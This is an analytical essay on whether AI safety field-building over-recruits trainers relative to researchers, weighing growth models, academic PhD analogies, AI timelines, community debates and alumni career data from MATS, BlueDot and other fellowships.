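Putting growth first works only if people switch to research in time. Ord wanted more effort on growth and planning in the decade after 2014 and more on research in the decades after that, so by his rough timetable the shift should have begun around 2024. When the EA Forum's curator asked readers in January 2026 whether the movement should have put more into growth and less into research over the past decade, one reader said yes, because the movement still lacked the talent and power needed for big problems. That reader may be right, but people who judge a field by the size of the problem it faces will nearly always find growth worthwhile, so they need some other way to decide when to stop.

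Kidd suggested that, as a last resort, funders could slow the field's growth by restricting grants. This is practical in AI safety because so much of the money comes from one funder. But he offered it as a remedy for falling quality and did not say how large the field should be before research takes priority. Field-builders also have a personal reason to delay that change, since many of their jobs depend on continued recruiting.

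The defence also requires that people be able to change roles, and 80,000 Hours says they generally find it easier to move from direct work into field-building than the reverse. Field-builders tend to work across many areas without going deep, and they may have little published work to show an employer. One reader of *Community builders spend too much time community building* thought that recruiting five excellent people might be the most useful thing a student organiser ever does, but that the organiser would personally benefit more from becoming an expert in something.

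Students seem to switch to research more easily. Kairos runs the Pathfinder Fellowship for people building university AI safety groups, and most participants so far have gone on to pursue research roles. But students have to find something new to do when they graduate anyway, and pursuing a research role isn't the same as getting one. Someone who has organised conferences for eight years would probably find the switch much harder. If most professional field-builders can't switch, the fixed-role result is the better guide, and new recruits should start going into research twice as far ahead of the deadline.

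The recruits also need to be about as good as the people who recruit them. Asya Bergal states this assumption in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, where recruiting an "equally talented" friend into direct work almost doubles the recruiter's lifetime impact. If the friend is half as good, the gain is half as large.

Small drops in research ability compound when recruits go on to recruit others. Suppose everyone brings in *g* people a year, but each recruit does only a fraction *q* as much research as the person who recruited them. After *t* years, the *k*th generation of recruits has (*gt*)^*k*/*k*! members, each doing *q*^*k* as much research as the founder. All generations together do *e*^(*qgt*) times as much research as the founder, so the field's research capacity grows at a rate of *qg* rather than *g*. With *g* = 1 and *q* = 0.8, nine years of recruiting produces about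 8,100 people who together do as much research as 1,340 founders would. The average member does about a sixth as much research as the founder, even though each recruit does 80% as much as their recruiter.

In response to the worry about quality, Kidd argues that recruiting more widely could raise the average, because most able people don't work on AI safety and later programmes such as MATS can turn away people who aren't good enough. He also expects a larger field to achieve more even if its average quality falls. In the example it does, producing 1,340 founders' worth of research instead of one, but the field would have to pay and supervise 8,100 people to get it. Recruits can also be better than their recruiters, as when a mediocre mathematician who is good company persuades a brilliant one to join.

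The timing results also depend on knowing the deadline. When people can switch freely and *g* = 1, those who plan for ten years will have done no research if the deadline arrives after five. If they plan for five years but have ten, they will have stopped recruiting after four years with about 55 people, who can do around 330 research-years in the remaining six. That is about 4% of what they could have achieved by recruiting for longer.

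Averaging over possible deadlines doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the deadline has a constant chance of about 10% of arriving each year. If the field spends another year recruiting, it takes a 10% risk of never doing any research, but if the deadline doesn't arrive, it has more than twice as many people. The same trade-off applies every year, so a planner who cared only about the expected number of research-years would put off research forever.

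In practice, recruiting gets harder as a movement grows. Ord expected a movement to grow quickly until it had reached the people who were easiest to interest, then level off. If each field-builder could bring in only one person every four years, *g* would be 0.25. People who can switch roles should then start research four years before the deadline. If roles are fixed, recruits should start going into research eight years before it. The model also gives every research-year equal value, although early research can show later researchers what to work on, which is a reason to start some research sooner than the model implies.

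### Professors and their PhD students

Academia is an example of a profession that trains far more people than it needs to replace its trainers. Professors train PhD students, some of whom become professors and train more. In *Too Many PhD Graduates or Too Few Academic Job Openings*, Larson, Ghaffarzadegan and Xue (2013) measured this with *R*₀, which in epidemiology is the number of people one infected person goes on to infect. They used it to mean the number of PhD students a professor graduates over a career.

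Larson and his co-authors estimated that an American engineering professor produces an average of 7.8 PhD graduates over a career. If the number of professorships stays the same, only one of them can take over the professor's post, so about 12.8% of graduates can get an academic position. The rest have to work outside academia, however good they are. Larson and his co-authors concluded that many parts of academia were already saturated.

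Roy, Velasco and Edwards (2024), in *Competition for engineering tenure-track faculty positions in the United States*, repeated the calculation for 2006 to 2021. For each year they divided the number of new engineering PhDs by the number of tenured and tenure-track professors, then multiplied by 20, the average length of a career in years. The result averaged 8.1, which gives a graduate roughly a one in eight chance of a professorship. It ranged from 2.5 in architectural engineering to 17.3 in environmental engineering, though the second figure may be too high because some universities count their environmental engineers under civil engineering.

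These numbers fit the model if professors count as field-builders. A professor who graduates 8.1 students in 20 years has a *g* of about 0.4, and a 20-year career gives a *d* of 0.05. The number of professors holds steady when *sg* = *d*, so *s* has to be about 0.12. The defenders are at least right that the share of recruits who become trainers has to fall in any field that keeps training people but stops adding trainers.

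The fall can be painful, though. Roy and colleagues found that between 2006 and 2014, the number of engineering PhDs per professor rose from 5.4 to about 9, and a graduate's chance of a professorship dropped from 18.5% to 10.9%. Both then levelled off. Departments did not train fewer people per professor as the odds worsened. Graduates suffered the consequences, much like the people in the LessWrong researcher's example who trained for jobs that didn't exist.

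A writer for Discover objected that Larson's method counts every PhD graduate as a would-be professor, although many choose to leave academia. A healthy *R*₀ could therefore be well above 1, and nobody can say how many PhDs are too many without knowing how many graduates leave by choice. Roy and colleagues cite a survey by the journal *Nature* in which fewer than half of 3,253 graduate students wanted a long-term academic career. Some of the others may have given up on one because the odds were so poor.

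For *The 10,000 PhDs project at the University of Toronto* (2019), Reithmeier, O'Leary and colleagues searched the internet for all 10,886 people who had earned a PhD there between 2000 and 2015, in every subject. They found that 26% were tenure-track professors in 2016. About half, including those professors, worked in higher education, and growing numbers of graduates were finding jobs in companies and government. So most of these graduates did not go on to train PhD students as tenure-track professors, although the 26% isn't directly comparable with the engineering figures, which are estimates for one group of subjects in a steady state.

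The comparison with AI safety fits researchers better than field-builders. An engineer with a PhD has done research by the time they graduate and can take those skills to a company. Field-builders gain social and entrepreneurial skills, but 80,000 Hours warns that the work counts for relatively little outside AI safety. If the field trained too many of them, they would have fewer other jobs to move into.

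### How much time is left

Waiting for recruits to mature makes less sense if transformative AI, AI powerful enough to change the course of civilisation, is only a few years away. One reader of Bergal's post expected AI to outperform top human experts by 2028, and thought that perhaps half the people who started on AI safety in the following year would never catch up with the best AI systems at AI research. On this view, people in field-building should already be putting less into the early stages of the pipeline.

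When another reader asked about timelines, Bergal agreed that they weaken the case for working with secondary-school students somewhat. But she said that other people, even some university students, often start doing useful work within a year of getting involved. She concluded that most field-building still looked very good even if transformative AI comes very soon. Someone else added that a few secondary-school students had been as quick.

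If recruits need *a* years of training before they can contribute, each provides only *τ* − *a* years of research, so people who can switch freely should stop recruiting *a* + 1/*g* years before the deadline. With *g* = 1, they should stop two years before the deadline if training takes one year, and four years before if it takes three. Ignoring training time can lead to absurd advice. The careers that 80,000 Hours credits to BlueDot since 2021 come to about three a year for each current staff member. At *g* = 3, everyone would recruit until four months before the deadline, leaving the last recruits almost no time to learn anything.

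Bergal's examples show that how long it takes to train someone depends heavily on when you start counting. Max Nadeau, now a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, met someone at a workshop who offered him a teaching assistant's job on a machine learning course run by Redwood Research. He had three weeks to learn the material, and the job led to an internship. Marius Hobbhahn did the MATS fellowship in early 2023 and then founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. But he had first read about the dangers of AI in 2015 and had studied machine learning up to PhD level to prepare.

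Neel Nanda, who now leads research at Google DeepMind, spent a year on three AI safety internships after his degree. He thought the first had achieved almost nothing directly and the second hadn't had much impact either, but the year convinced him that he could have a career in the field. Success stories like his can't show how long it takes to train a typical recruit. A year seems plausible for someone who already has strong technical skills, and optimistic for a complete beginner.

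Even if Bergal is right about training time, she hasn't fully answered the objection that AI will overtake newcomers. A recruit who becomes useful after ten months won't contribute much if an AI system can do the same work better a month later. The recruit's deadline is when their work stops adding anything, which may be well before AI transforms the world.

MATS Research's interviews give this worry some support. Employers expected to need fewer junior people for technical execution within two to five years. They also found that senior engineers got much more out of AI tools, because junior ones often accepted badly designed code without noticing. Employers still expected to want people with good judgement about which research to pursue, but such judgement usually takes longer to develop than the ability to run an experiment.

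Another of Bergal's readers replied that people in AI safety do very little of their good through research, and more by helping others understand what is at stake and what might reduce the danger. The reader who worried that AI would overtake newcomers agreed that this argument applied much less to policy and communication. This is a good reason to train people for that work, but the pipeline mostly trains researchers.

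Ord has since argued that nobody should plan around a single date. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), he put the median date for transformative AI at 2038, with an 80% chance that it would arrive between 3 and 100 years from then. Even Daniel Kokotajlo, who is known for expecting powerful AI soon, gave a one in ten chance that AI matching top experts at nearly everything was more than 25 years away. In July 2026 Ord told Rob Wiblin in an interview that human-level AI could easily take more than another decade.

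Ord thinks there is about a one in five chance of transformative AI within five years. A project that needs five years to produce results therefore keeps about 80% of the value it would have if timing didn't matter. He counts training students and building a movement among such projects, and thinks people in AI safety probably undervalue them. But he points out that direct work is worth more now, while few people are doing it, and that this can matter more than the risk of finishing too late. He guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years to produce results should still choose it about half the time.

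This defence is more modest than the one Ord gave in 2014, when he was willing to leave most specialist research for later decades. He now wants a mix of projects, some that produce results soon and others that take years. A field that followed this advice would always have some people recruiting and training newcomers, and a substantial number doing research from the start.

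## The opposing view that AI safety has too few field-builders

Ord's advice doesn't specify how many people should be recruiting and training others at any one time. The pyramid critics think too many people already do this work, while Asya Bergal and several others think too few do, and that some of the field's researchers would do more good by switching to it.

### Should some researchers switch?

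In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Bergal thinks many marginal hires at eight employers that do technical or policy work could found a top field-building organisation or help set its strategy as an early employee, and would have more impact there. Marginal hires are the last few people each employer would take on before it stopped hiring. The employers are Apollo, Redwood, METR, RAND, GovAI, Epoch, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic's safety teams.

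Her main reason is the multiplier argument that a researcher contributes one career, while a field-builder can add several by bringing in other people. The argument works only if those people would not have joined anyway.

Bergal says she has no rigorous way to compare field-building with direct work and that people could make various plausible cases, so she offers her intuitions. In 2021 she split her time between technical grants and field-building grants, and she moved to field-building full time partly because that team seemed several times as impactful, perhaps ten times. Technical grants have looked better to her since then. She was also comparing two kinds of grantmaking, which is different from comparing a researcher at METR with the founder of a new fellowship. Her survey and career stories suggest that programmes can change what people work on, but they don't show whether field-building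 is more valuable than direct work.

A reader of Ryan Kidd's post on founders argued that founding an organisation could add more than taking a job at one. A new hire adds only the difference between their work and what the next candidate would have done, whereas a new organisation might not have existed without its founder. If a researcher would do ten units of good work in a job and the runner-up would do eight, the researcher adds only two by taking it, so even a modest new organisation could be worth more.

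80,000 Hours reports a significant gap between the best and second-best candidates for many AI safety jobs, and says some employers struggle to fill a post at all. Someone who takes one of these jobs may therefore be hard to replace. Founders can be replaceable too, if a funder wants a certain conference and would pay someone else to run it.

Bergal's team gave away more than $150 million in 2025 and has eleven staff, a third of Coefficient Giving's AI grantmaking capacity. So the shortage she describes is of people, not money. One LessWrong commenter expected the shortage to get worse because donors connected with Anthropic would soon have much more to give, and there wouldn't be enough good projects to fund.

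Someone in the same thread proposed insurance for people who worry about leaving a secure research job. A funder would guarantee promising founders $2,000 to $5,000 a month for up to five years if their project failed and they couldn't find other decent work. This would cost at most $120,000 to $300,000 per person. The proposer expected most founders to find a job within months, which would keep the cost low. If field-builders instead have as much trouble moving back into research as 80,000 Hours suggests, the insurance would cost more but would also be more needed.

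Bergal asked colleagues and others for their opinions. Julian Hazell, who works on AI governance at Coefficient Giving, said he would move "a decent number" of people from research and policy into field-building. Another colleague, Trevor Levin, agreed that the field badly needs more talented people. Their employer funds much of the field-building they want to expand, and Hazell says one of its career grants helped him get started.

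Buck Shlegeris has a different interest, since he runs Redwood, which could lose staff if people took Bergal's advice. He didn't know how many of the marginal hires could do what she described, but thought those who could should strongly consider it. He saw Redwood and MATS as two philosophies for getting more technical safety research done, and found it very unclear which was better. But he said that a rule of thumb against working on MATS in its early days "seems to have gotten wrecked by posterity".

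That is a fair point about MATS, and Redwood has benefited from the programme. Adam Kaufman, who works at Redwood, first came there as a MATS fellow. But people discuss MATS because it succeeded. To know whether the rule of thumb was bad, Shlegeris would also need to count the programmes that occupied capable people for a year or two and then closed.

### When the multiplier works backwards

Field-building can also multiply harm. Bergal mentions programmes that misrepresent the ideas, put off people who would have been sympathetic, or give power to people who make the field worse. She still expects careful, well-informed field-builders to do much more good than harm.

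One LessWrong commenter spent much of 2018 to 2020 helping with recruitment workshops for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety nonprofit. The commenter's clearest effect was on a participant who arrived uninterested in AI safety and left planning to work on it. A few months later, this person quit their job and went to OpenAI to work on capabilities (making AI more powerful). The commenter guessed that the workshops did more good than harm, but warned that a recruiter may change someone's career after a few conversations, without knowing them well enough to predict what they will do.

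Another commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* went further, arguing that if the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic counts as a result of efforts to get people thinking about AI risk, those efforts have probably done more harm than good. Bergal replied that anyone who blames field-building for the AI companies must also credit it with the movement that worries about catastrophe, without which she thought the world would be worse off. She added that AI now attracts so much money and interest from elsewhere that a training programme can't speed it up by much. Her second answer is the stronger one for decisions today because it doesn't require settling what would have happened without OpenAI.

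### Kidd's argument about status

Defenders of field-building need to explain why so few people do it if it is so valuable. In *AI safety undervalues founders* (November 2025), Kidd argued that researchers and prolific writers get more status than founders and field-builders, and that this drives would-be founders out of AI safety.

Research jobs also tend to bring better pay and access to offices and advisers, so an ambitious newcomer has good reason to become a researcher. Kidd traced the status gap to the academics and technical workers who started the movements AI safety grew out of. Those movements admired the lone genius more than the person who could organise a hundred others. He also complained that the 80,000 Hours podcast rarely interviews founders unless they also do a lot of research.

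He thinks temperament makes the shortage worse, because sceptical, risk-averse people are more likely to worry about AI, while people who enjoy risk are more likely to start organisations. Grantmakers have added to the problem by holding back young organisations that wanted to grow.

Kidd called his post "a lot of hot takes" with less support than he would have liked. As co-leader of MATS, he would also gain if funders and newcomers took his advice. His list of successful founders includes people who started Redwood, METR and Apollo, which are research organisations, and starting one creates research jobs. Someone who makes the pyramid-scheme criticism could welcome more founders of that kind and still think AI safety has enough people running courses and fellowships.

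Neel Nanda, the Google DeepMind researcher whose early internships Bergal's post mentioned, thought founding an organisation was already "pretty high status", at least once it seemed to be going well. He was more worried about encouraging junior people to become founders, because founders constantly have to make hard decisions with no mentor to defer to and often no clear sign when they have got one wrong. He thought field-building was a bit less risky than starting a research organisation but still required strong connections and a sense of what would work. He struggled to think of a successful AI safety organisation without at least one highly experienced founder.

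Kidd answered that he hadn't mainly been addressing junior people, and he used Nanda himself as a counterexample. When Kidd first asked him to mentor for MATS, Nanda had written relatively few papers and, as far as Kidd knew, had little experience of mentoring or field-building. Kidd now counts him among the most impactful mentors and field-builders in AI safety. This example supports taking a chance on a promising researcher as a mentor, but Nanda was joining a programme that somebody else ran, and Nanda's warning was about people starting their own.

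They agreed that strong researchers should found research organisations. Kidd thought people could do field-building and advocacy without research skills, and that the bar for experience "might be surprisingly low". Another commenter replied that nobody should build a field they don't understand, which is similar to the LessWrong researcher's argument about training programmes.

A harsher critic of Kidd's post made a similar argument about incentives. A bad ordinary start-up runs out of customers, but an AI safety nonprofit has none, so its leaders must understand the problem themselves to tell whether they are doing any good. The critic thought MATS suffered because almost nobody on its staff was a great researcher or tried to do the kind of work it teaches.

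The two then disagreed about whether MATS was getting better. Kidd said the standard had risen with every programme for four years, citing higher ratings of fellows by their mentors and a fall in the acceptance rate from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025. The critic thought the typical fellow had become worse, and claimed that half of them couldn't explain why AI might threaten humanity's existence. The critic wasn't reassured by the falling acceptance rate, arguing that prestigious programmes attract people who are good at getting into them.

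Someone who had taken part in both the fourth and eighth cohorts thought average quality had perhaps slipped slightly between them, though the fourth had more very incompetent people as well as more outstanding ones. They said some fellows in the eighth seemed never to have thought much about existential risk, but most were very concerned about it.

Kidd and the critic were partly applying different standards. Kidd accepted that many mentors now care mainly about whether a fellow can carry out machine learning research, and he saw that as an advantage. The critic wanted people who understood the larger problem. More field-builders would help most if they knew which kind of person the field needed, but Kidd and the critic, both well informed, disagreed about that.

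### How research programmes filter people out

In August 2025 a graduate of Non-Trivial, a selective fellowship for people not yet at university, argued on the EA Forum that the talent pipeline selects for research ability even when the field needs something else. The writer had spent six months applying for fellowships without success. Of more than twenty full-time programmes, the writer knew of only three for people who didn't want to be researchers, and each accepted at most 2% of applicants.

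According to this argument, people who get into research fellowships tend to stay in AI safety, and some later move into policy, advocacy or management. They got in because they were unusually good at research, so their later job may depend on their second-best skill. But someone who is better than 94% of people at research and 99% at advocacy never gets in.

The size of this loss depends on how strongly research ability correlates with advocacy ability. If the fellowships take the top 5% of researchers and the two abilities are unrelated, they admit only 5% of the best advocates. If good researchers also tend to be good advocates, the loss is smaller.

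The writer also thought that people get their idea of a useful career from the programmes they can see. Thousands apply for research fellowships, while only a tiny fraction contact organisations to offer other kinds of work. This is nearly the reverse of Williamson's account, in which students copy organisers and end up organising. Both could be right, since she was describing student groups in 2022, before many of today's research fellowships existed.

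The last part of the argument compared two imaginary job candidates. One goes through MATS, becomes a researcher and gets promoted to research manager. The other earns an MBA, manages people at a technology company and discovers AI safety in mid-career. The writer expected employers to prefer the first because MATS looks like proof of commitment to the cause.

An experienced hirer agreed with the choice but for a different reason, arguing that a researcher can learn to manage people adequately, whereas the manager would lack the technical understanding to set good priorities. The hirer had employed several people who looked less committed than either candidate, but admitted that two or three good hires might have been rejected if the person reading their applications hadn't recognised what made them stand out, a problem MATS graduates don't have. A mathematician who used to be a civil servant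 also thought technical skills were harder to teach than leadership, because he or she had once taught maths to non-technical staff at an EA organisation and all of them had dropped out.

These replies work well for jobs leading technical teams but are much less convincing for jobs organising conferences or persuading legislators. The programmes have also started to change. Covarrubias, of Kairos, advertised 18 projects for generalists and other non-researchers in SPAR's autumn 2026 round.

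The argument supports more training for people who don't do research, but many of them wouldn't be field-builders. Policy work is direct work, and an operations manager who keeps a research group running isn't recruiting anyone. AI safety could be badly short of policy and operations staff and still have plenty of field-builders.

### What hard-to-fill jobs show

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) runs a three-month fellowship for people who want policy jobs. Thousands of people applied for one round, according to 80,000 Hours. IAPS was also trying to hire someone to help run the fellowship, but only a few qualified people applied.

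The contrast is less stark than it sounds, because it compares all the applicants for the fellowship with only the qualified applicants for the job. Suppose 3,000 people applied for 30 places and 5% were qualified. There would be five qualified applicants for each place, and a job with five qualified applicants would be just as easy to fill. The real proportions may be very different, but without them the comparison can't show a shortage.

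Field-builders who have hired for both research and other jobs make a fairer comparison. They say research jobs often attract dozens of qualified applicants, while the other jobs may attract between zero and five, even when hundreds apply. They counted applicants as qualified if they were competent, knew a meaningful amount about AI safety and were strongly committed to the mission. These field-builders were announcing a new training programme for generalists, so they had a reason to stress the shortage, but they also had to fill these jobs themselves.

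Another group of EA Forum writers interviewed staff at AI safety organisations and got more mixed answers. Some organisations struggled to hire for operations and management, while a small research organisation had solved the problem by hiring someone it knew through a referral. Several interviewees said there were plenty of keen junior people, but they couldn't find senior people with years of experience outside AI safety.

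A reader who ran a career bootcamp was surprised by the reported shortage, because the bootcamp regularly attracted experienced generalists who wanted to work on AI safety. The reader asked to be put in touch with the organisations that needed them. Most interviewees hired mainly through personal connections, so some of the shortage may come from employers and candidates failing to find each other, which training more newcomers would do little to fix.

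80,000 Hours also says leaders across AI safety broadly agreed that many people in direct work should switch to field-building. It doesn't say how many leaders it asked or how it chose them. 80,000 Hours is itself a field-building organisation. Coefficient Giving funds it and Bergal gave feedback on drafts of its article, so the article and Bergal's post aren't fully independent evidence.

Even a real shortage of programme staff wouldn't refute the pyramid critics. A vacancy at a fellowship shows only that the fellowship wants another employee, and the pyramid scheme Koscot also wanted more distributors. Anyone who argues that AI safety needs more field-builders has to show that filling these jobs would lead to more or better direct work than the people hired would do elsewhere.

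### Is research the right thing to count?

A LessWrong commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* would object to that last test if "direct work" meant research. The commenter, mentioned in the discussion of timelines, thinks people in AI safety do most of their good by helping others understand the danger, and also sees value in building tools that help countries, companies or politicians coordinate. On this view, a field with few research posts might be doing well, and the critics are wrong to judge it by the number of those posts.

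The commenter also considers most current alignment research useless, but said the argument doesn't depend on this, since most work in any field is useless. The argument relies on one person's judgement of where the benefits come from, without figures. Research and public understanding are also hard to separate, because a journalist explaining to the public how difficult alignment is needs evidence from research. Even Kidd's harsh critic, who thinks little of the safety work at AI companies, granted that safety researchers have produced such evidence.

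If the commenter is right that public understanding is the main thing AI safety produces, then some field-builders are doing direct work. 80,000 Hours counts its podcast, its video series *AI in Context* and the scenario *AI 2027* as field-building because they are often someone's first introduction to AI safety. The same video could help a legislator's aide write a better law without recruiting the aide, and could also lead Hanna to sign up for BlueDot's course. Its makers may not know which happens more often.

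SPAR's staff mostly help beginners learn to do research, and that training achieves little if research achieves little.

The commenter's argument also needs a limit. If persuading anyone that AI is dangerous counts as a success, whatever they do next, then a movement whose members only recruited one another would look healthy. The Federal Trade Commission avoided this problem by asking whether Koscot's products reached buyers outside the scheme. The equivalent test for AI safety is whether an understanding of AI risk reaches people who will never join the field but whose decisions affect it, such as voters, legislators and company executives. A conference where they meet researchers could pass this test, but teaching a student about AI risk only so that they can teach the next reading group does not pass it yet.

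Another comment in the discussion suggested judging field-building roughly by the incentives people face where they end up. It is bad if they are rewarded for building more powerful AI or gaining power themselves, and good if their main incentive is to help others understand what is going on. By that standard, a MATS graduate who joins an AI company might be a worse result than one who teaches a good course for policymakers. A critic who counted only research jobs would rank the two the other way round.

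## Where graduates of the training programmes end up

The pyramid critics' most easily tested claim is that graduates of AI safety training programmes mostly become field-builders. This is very unlikely to be true of MATS, the fellowship with the most published data, and is probably false of the other research fellowships too. Much less is known about student groups, where the criticism started.

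Programmes usually report how many of their graduates still work in AI safety, but this figure can't settle whether the criticism is right because it counts researchers and field-builders together. Suppose Hanna finishes her fellowship and takes a job at Kairos, helping to run SPAR. She counts as having stayed in the field, although she has done exactly what the critics complain about. If 80% of a programme's alumni work in AI safety, they could all be researchers, all field-builders, or any mixture of the two.

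### What LinkedIn shows about nine fellowships

Christopher Clay compiled the broadest dataset for *Where do AI safety fellows go?* by going through 647 people's profiles by hand. He is the Non-Trivial graduate who argued, in *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised for researchers*, that the fellowships select too narrowly for research ability. He chose nine "late-stage" fellowships, which he thought could lead straight to a job. Most train researchers, but Tarbell trains journalists and Talos focuses on placing people in governance jobs.

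Clay found that about 80% of alumni were working in AI safety, most of them at nonprofits. He also estimated that about 4.5%, or 30 people, worked at leading AI companies outside the safety teams. He didn't count field-builders, and the nonprofit figure doesn't show how many there were, because it covers both field-building organisations like Kairos and MATS and research organisations like Redwood and FAR.AI.

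The 80% is a rough figure. Clay worked it out quickly, partly with AI tools, and told a reader that he had no formal definition of working in AI safety. He could only find people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn, which he thinks is between a third and a half of all alumni. The true figure would be between 27% and 40% if everyone he missed had left the field, and at least 90% if they had all stayed.

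One reader suspected that the missing people were more likely to have left the field, since someone who now works on ordinary software has little reason to advertise an AI safety fellowship. The reader also thought some senior people might have removed any mention of their fellowship to avoid messages from strangers. Clay's sample also included people still on a fellowship, who had not yet had a chance to leave.

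### Fellows who do another fellowship

Clay's data are better for measuring how often people go from one fellowship to the next. The table gives the share of each programme's fellows who did another fellowship before or after it.

| Fellowship | People found | Another fellowship before | Another fellowship after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 15.1% | 6.9% |
| GovAI | 118 | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| ERA | 84 | 9.5% | 20.2% |
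| Pivotal | 67 | 11.9% | 14.9% |
| Talos | 62 | 17.7% | 19.4% |
| Apart | 52 | 11.5% | 17.3% |
| PIBBSS | 31 | 16.1% | 9.7% |
| Tarbell | 21 | 4.8% | 0% |
| IAPS | 12 | 33.3% | 0% |
| All | 647 | 12.4% | 11.1% |

Fellows seem to go from ERA to the other programmes, while people tend to reach MATS later. More than one in ten fellows took another fellowship afterwards, which Clay thought inefficient because none of the nine programmes was meant to be much more senior than the rest.

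Several readers were less bothered. One had found that about 10% of each MATS cohort had done MATS before, and compared this to undergraduates doing several internships. Another pointed out that some people need three months to change careers and others need six. That seems to me the right way to read an 11% average, though the true figure is probably higher, because recent fellows have had little time to start another programme and people often leave less prestigious ones off their profiles.

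One reader wondered how many people return to the programmes mainly for the stipend and would be better off with a research grant. If many do, that suggests a shortage of research posts rather than too many field-builders.

### What MATS knows about its alumni

In 2024 MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran between winter 2021–22 and summer 2023. Seventy-two people (46%) replied. Of these, 49% had a job or internship in AI alignment (giving AI systems the right goals) or control (keeping them safe even if their goals are wrong). Another 29% were doing alignment research independently. The published statistics include one respondent who was working on capabilities. Two others who were doing so replied too late for MATS to include them.

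Since 78% were working on alignment, at most 22%, or 16 people, could have been field-builders. The real number was probably lower, because those 16 included one person working on capabilities and probably a postdoc who thought about alignment only in their spare time.

Field-builders are unlikely to be a majority of alumni when the people who didn't reply are included. The response rate implies about 157 alumni in total, so a majority would be 79. Even if all 16 remaining respondents were field-builders, another 63 would have to come from the 85 or so people who didn't reply, or about three in four of them. A share that high is hard to believe, especially as field-builders would be unusually likely to answer a survey from a field-building organisation.

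Someone who ran a training programme might have described their job as working on alignment, which weakens the calculation. Ryan Kidd, a MATS alumnus, could plausibly have chosen that answer, but many alumni would have had to do the same to change the result.

MATS also invited alumni to describe other achievements, giving volunteering for a field-building project as an example, and sixteen did. In the selection MATS published, one person had interested more people at their university in alignment research, and another had organised two conferences on a research topic. Neither answer shows that the person had stopped doing research.

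One respondent described the kind of drift that worries the critics. They planned to decide whether to stay in technical research after finishing their current project. If they left, they might make grants or help with a programme like MATS. Another had spent years applying for AI safety jobs that fitted their constraints, now found short-term grants too stressful, and might take a field-building job because they lacked a stable research post.

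More recent figures from MATS are less detailed. In a 2026 announcement, MATS said that 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 were working directly in AI safety or security. It also said that 10% had co-founded AI safety start-ups that were still active. The 80% may not be comparable with the 78% from 2024, because the earlier figure covered alignment work specifically and "AI safety or security" could include much more.

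Founders aren't necessarily field-builders either. The start-ups that MATS lists include Apollo Research, Timaeus and Theorem, which do research or build products.

Someone at MATS has also said on LessWrong that its long-term career records show eight alumni in safety jobs for every one in capabilities. The 2024 survey gave more than fifty to one. Later cohorts may have gone into capabilities more often, but people who had left safety work were probably also less willing to fill in the survey. The same bias would make the 78% too high, but it would not mean that the people missing from the survey had become field-builders.

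MATS published a breakdown for one group, the 36 fellows who stayed on for an extension after the main programme. It covers what they were doing in December 2024, within five months of finishing. A third were doing independent research, 22% were on a PhD and 17% hadn't found a job. Another 6% were building skills in industry, and only two people (6%) worked at technical safety organisations.

Those categories add up to 84%, so at most about six of the 36 could have gone into field-building. About six others had no job. Five months is too soon to judge anyone's career, but for this group the shortage of research posts looks like a bigger problem than a surplus of recruiters.

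Despite its age, the 2024 survey is better evidence than one from the third quarter of 2025, until someone resolves the inconsistencies in the newer results. Those results appear in an unsigned analysis of how MATS selects its fellows, which seems to be internal work because it makes recommendations for the next round. In the text, the share of respondents at AI safety organisations is 50–80% or more, depending on the cohort, but in the table it is 83–100%. The table also lists every respondent from the latest cohort as working at a leading AI company and 94% of them as working at an AI safety organisation, so the categories must overlap almost completely. It includes only 106 of the 123 respondents.

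In the comments on *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd said that MATS mostly places people as "Iterators", its name for researchers who run and refine experiments. This fits the older data. Kidd wants more field-builders, so he had no obvious reason to understate how many MATS produced.

### Courses and student groups

Fellowships choose people who already want to do research, so their graduates are a fairly easy test for defenders of AI safety recruitment. Introductory courses and student groups take people at a much earlier stage.

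BlueDot's courses have reached more than 7,000 people, and 80,000 Hours says nearly 1,000 of them, or about one in seven, now have full-time roles in AI safety. The organisation doesn't say how many of those roles are in field-building. It also seems to use a broad definition of an AI safety role, since it puts the whole field at only somewhat over a thousand people in 2025.

Some of the 1,000 were already in the field when they enrolled. The organisers of an early alignment course, run from Effective Altruism Cambridge before BlueDot existed, checked the CVs and applications of the 342 people they accepted and estimated that 18 of them (5%) already worked on AI safety. At the same rate, about 350 of the 7,000 would have been in the field before they took the course.

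Six in seven people who take a BlueDot course have so far become neither researchers nor professional field-builders.

The pyramid-scheme criticism is more likely to hold for Kairos's Pathfinder Fellowship, because its participants are student organisers. Emma Williamson feared that organising tends to become a career by default, yet most participants have gone on to pursue research roles. 80,000 Hours regards this as a loss because their experience would suit them to field-building.

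This is the best evidence against Williamson's account as applied to AI safety today, but it includes no figures, and "most" could mean 55% or 95%. 80,000 Hours also mentions the programme while arguing that field-builders are scarce, so it had a reason to choose this example. Pathfinder's participants are organisers who won a place on a fellowship, so they may be more ambitious than the average student organiser.

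There is less data on SPAR and on ARENA, which teaches machine learning skills for alignment research. Clay found 13 people who had moved directly between SPAR and MATS, and seven who had moved between ARENA and MATS, so some graduates of these programmes continue training as researchers. Thirteen is a small number given that more than 500 people now take part in each round of SPAR, but many fellows probably don't list SPAR on LinkedIn, and earlier rounds may have been smaller.

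Few programmes train people specifically for field-building. The Astra Fellowship, run by Constellation, had only two fellows in its field-building track in the first half of 2026 and then dropped the track. Constellation and Kairos replaced it with a separate programme, the Generator Residency, in which people spend three months launching a project. MATS's first cohort with a field-building track was due to finish on 4 December 2026, so there is no data yet on its graduates' careers.

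Kairos and Constellation estimate that about 300 of the 2,300 people training as fellows in 2026 are on programmes for something other than research. Even if all 300 became field-builders, they would make up only 13% of the total, and many are training for policy or journalism. Research fellows can switch to field-building later, so the eventual share could be higher, but the fellowships aren't designed to train recruiters.

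### Asking people how they got there

In a 2023 survey, Coefficient Giving asked 329 people in or near the field for the four biggest influences on their careers. Sixty per cent named at least one programme or organisation that Coefficient Giving's field-building team was funding. A quarter named a university group, 20% named 80,000 Hours and 12% named an effective altruism conference.

In the 2023 survey, only six people named MATS and five named the online course that BlueDot now runs, while 37 named the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn about AI. Both programmes were still young then, so a survey today might give quite different results.

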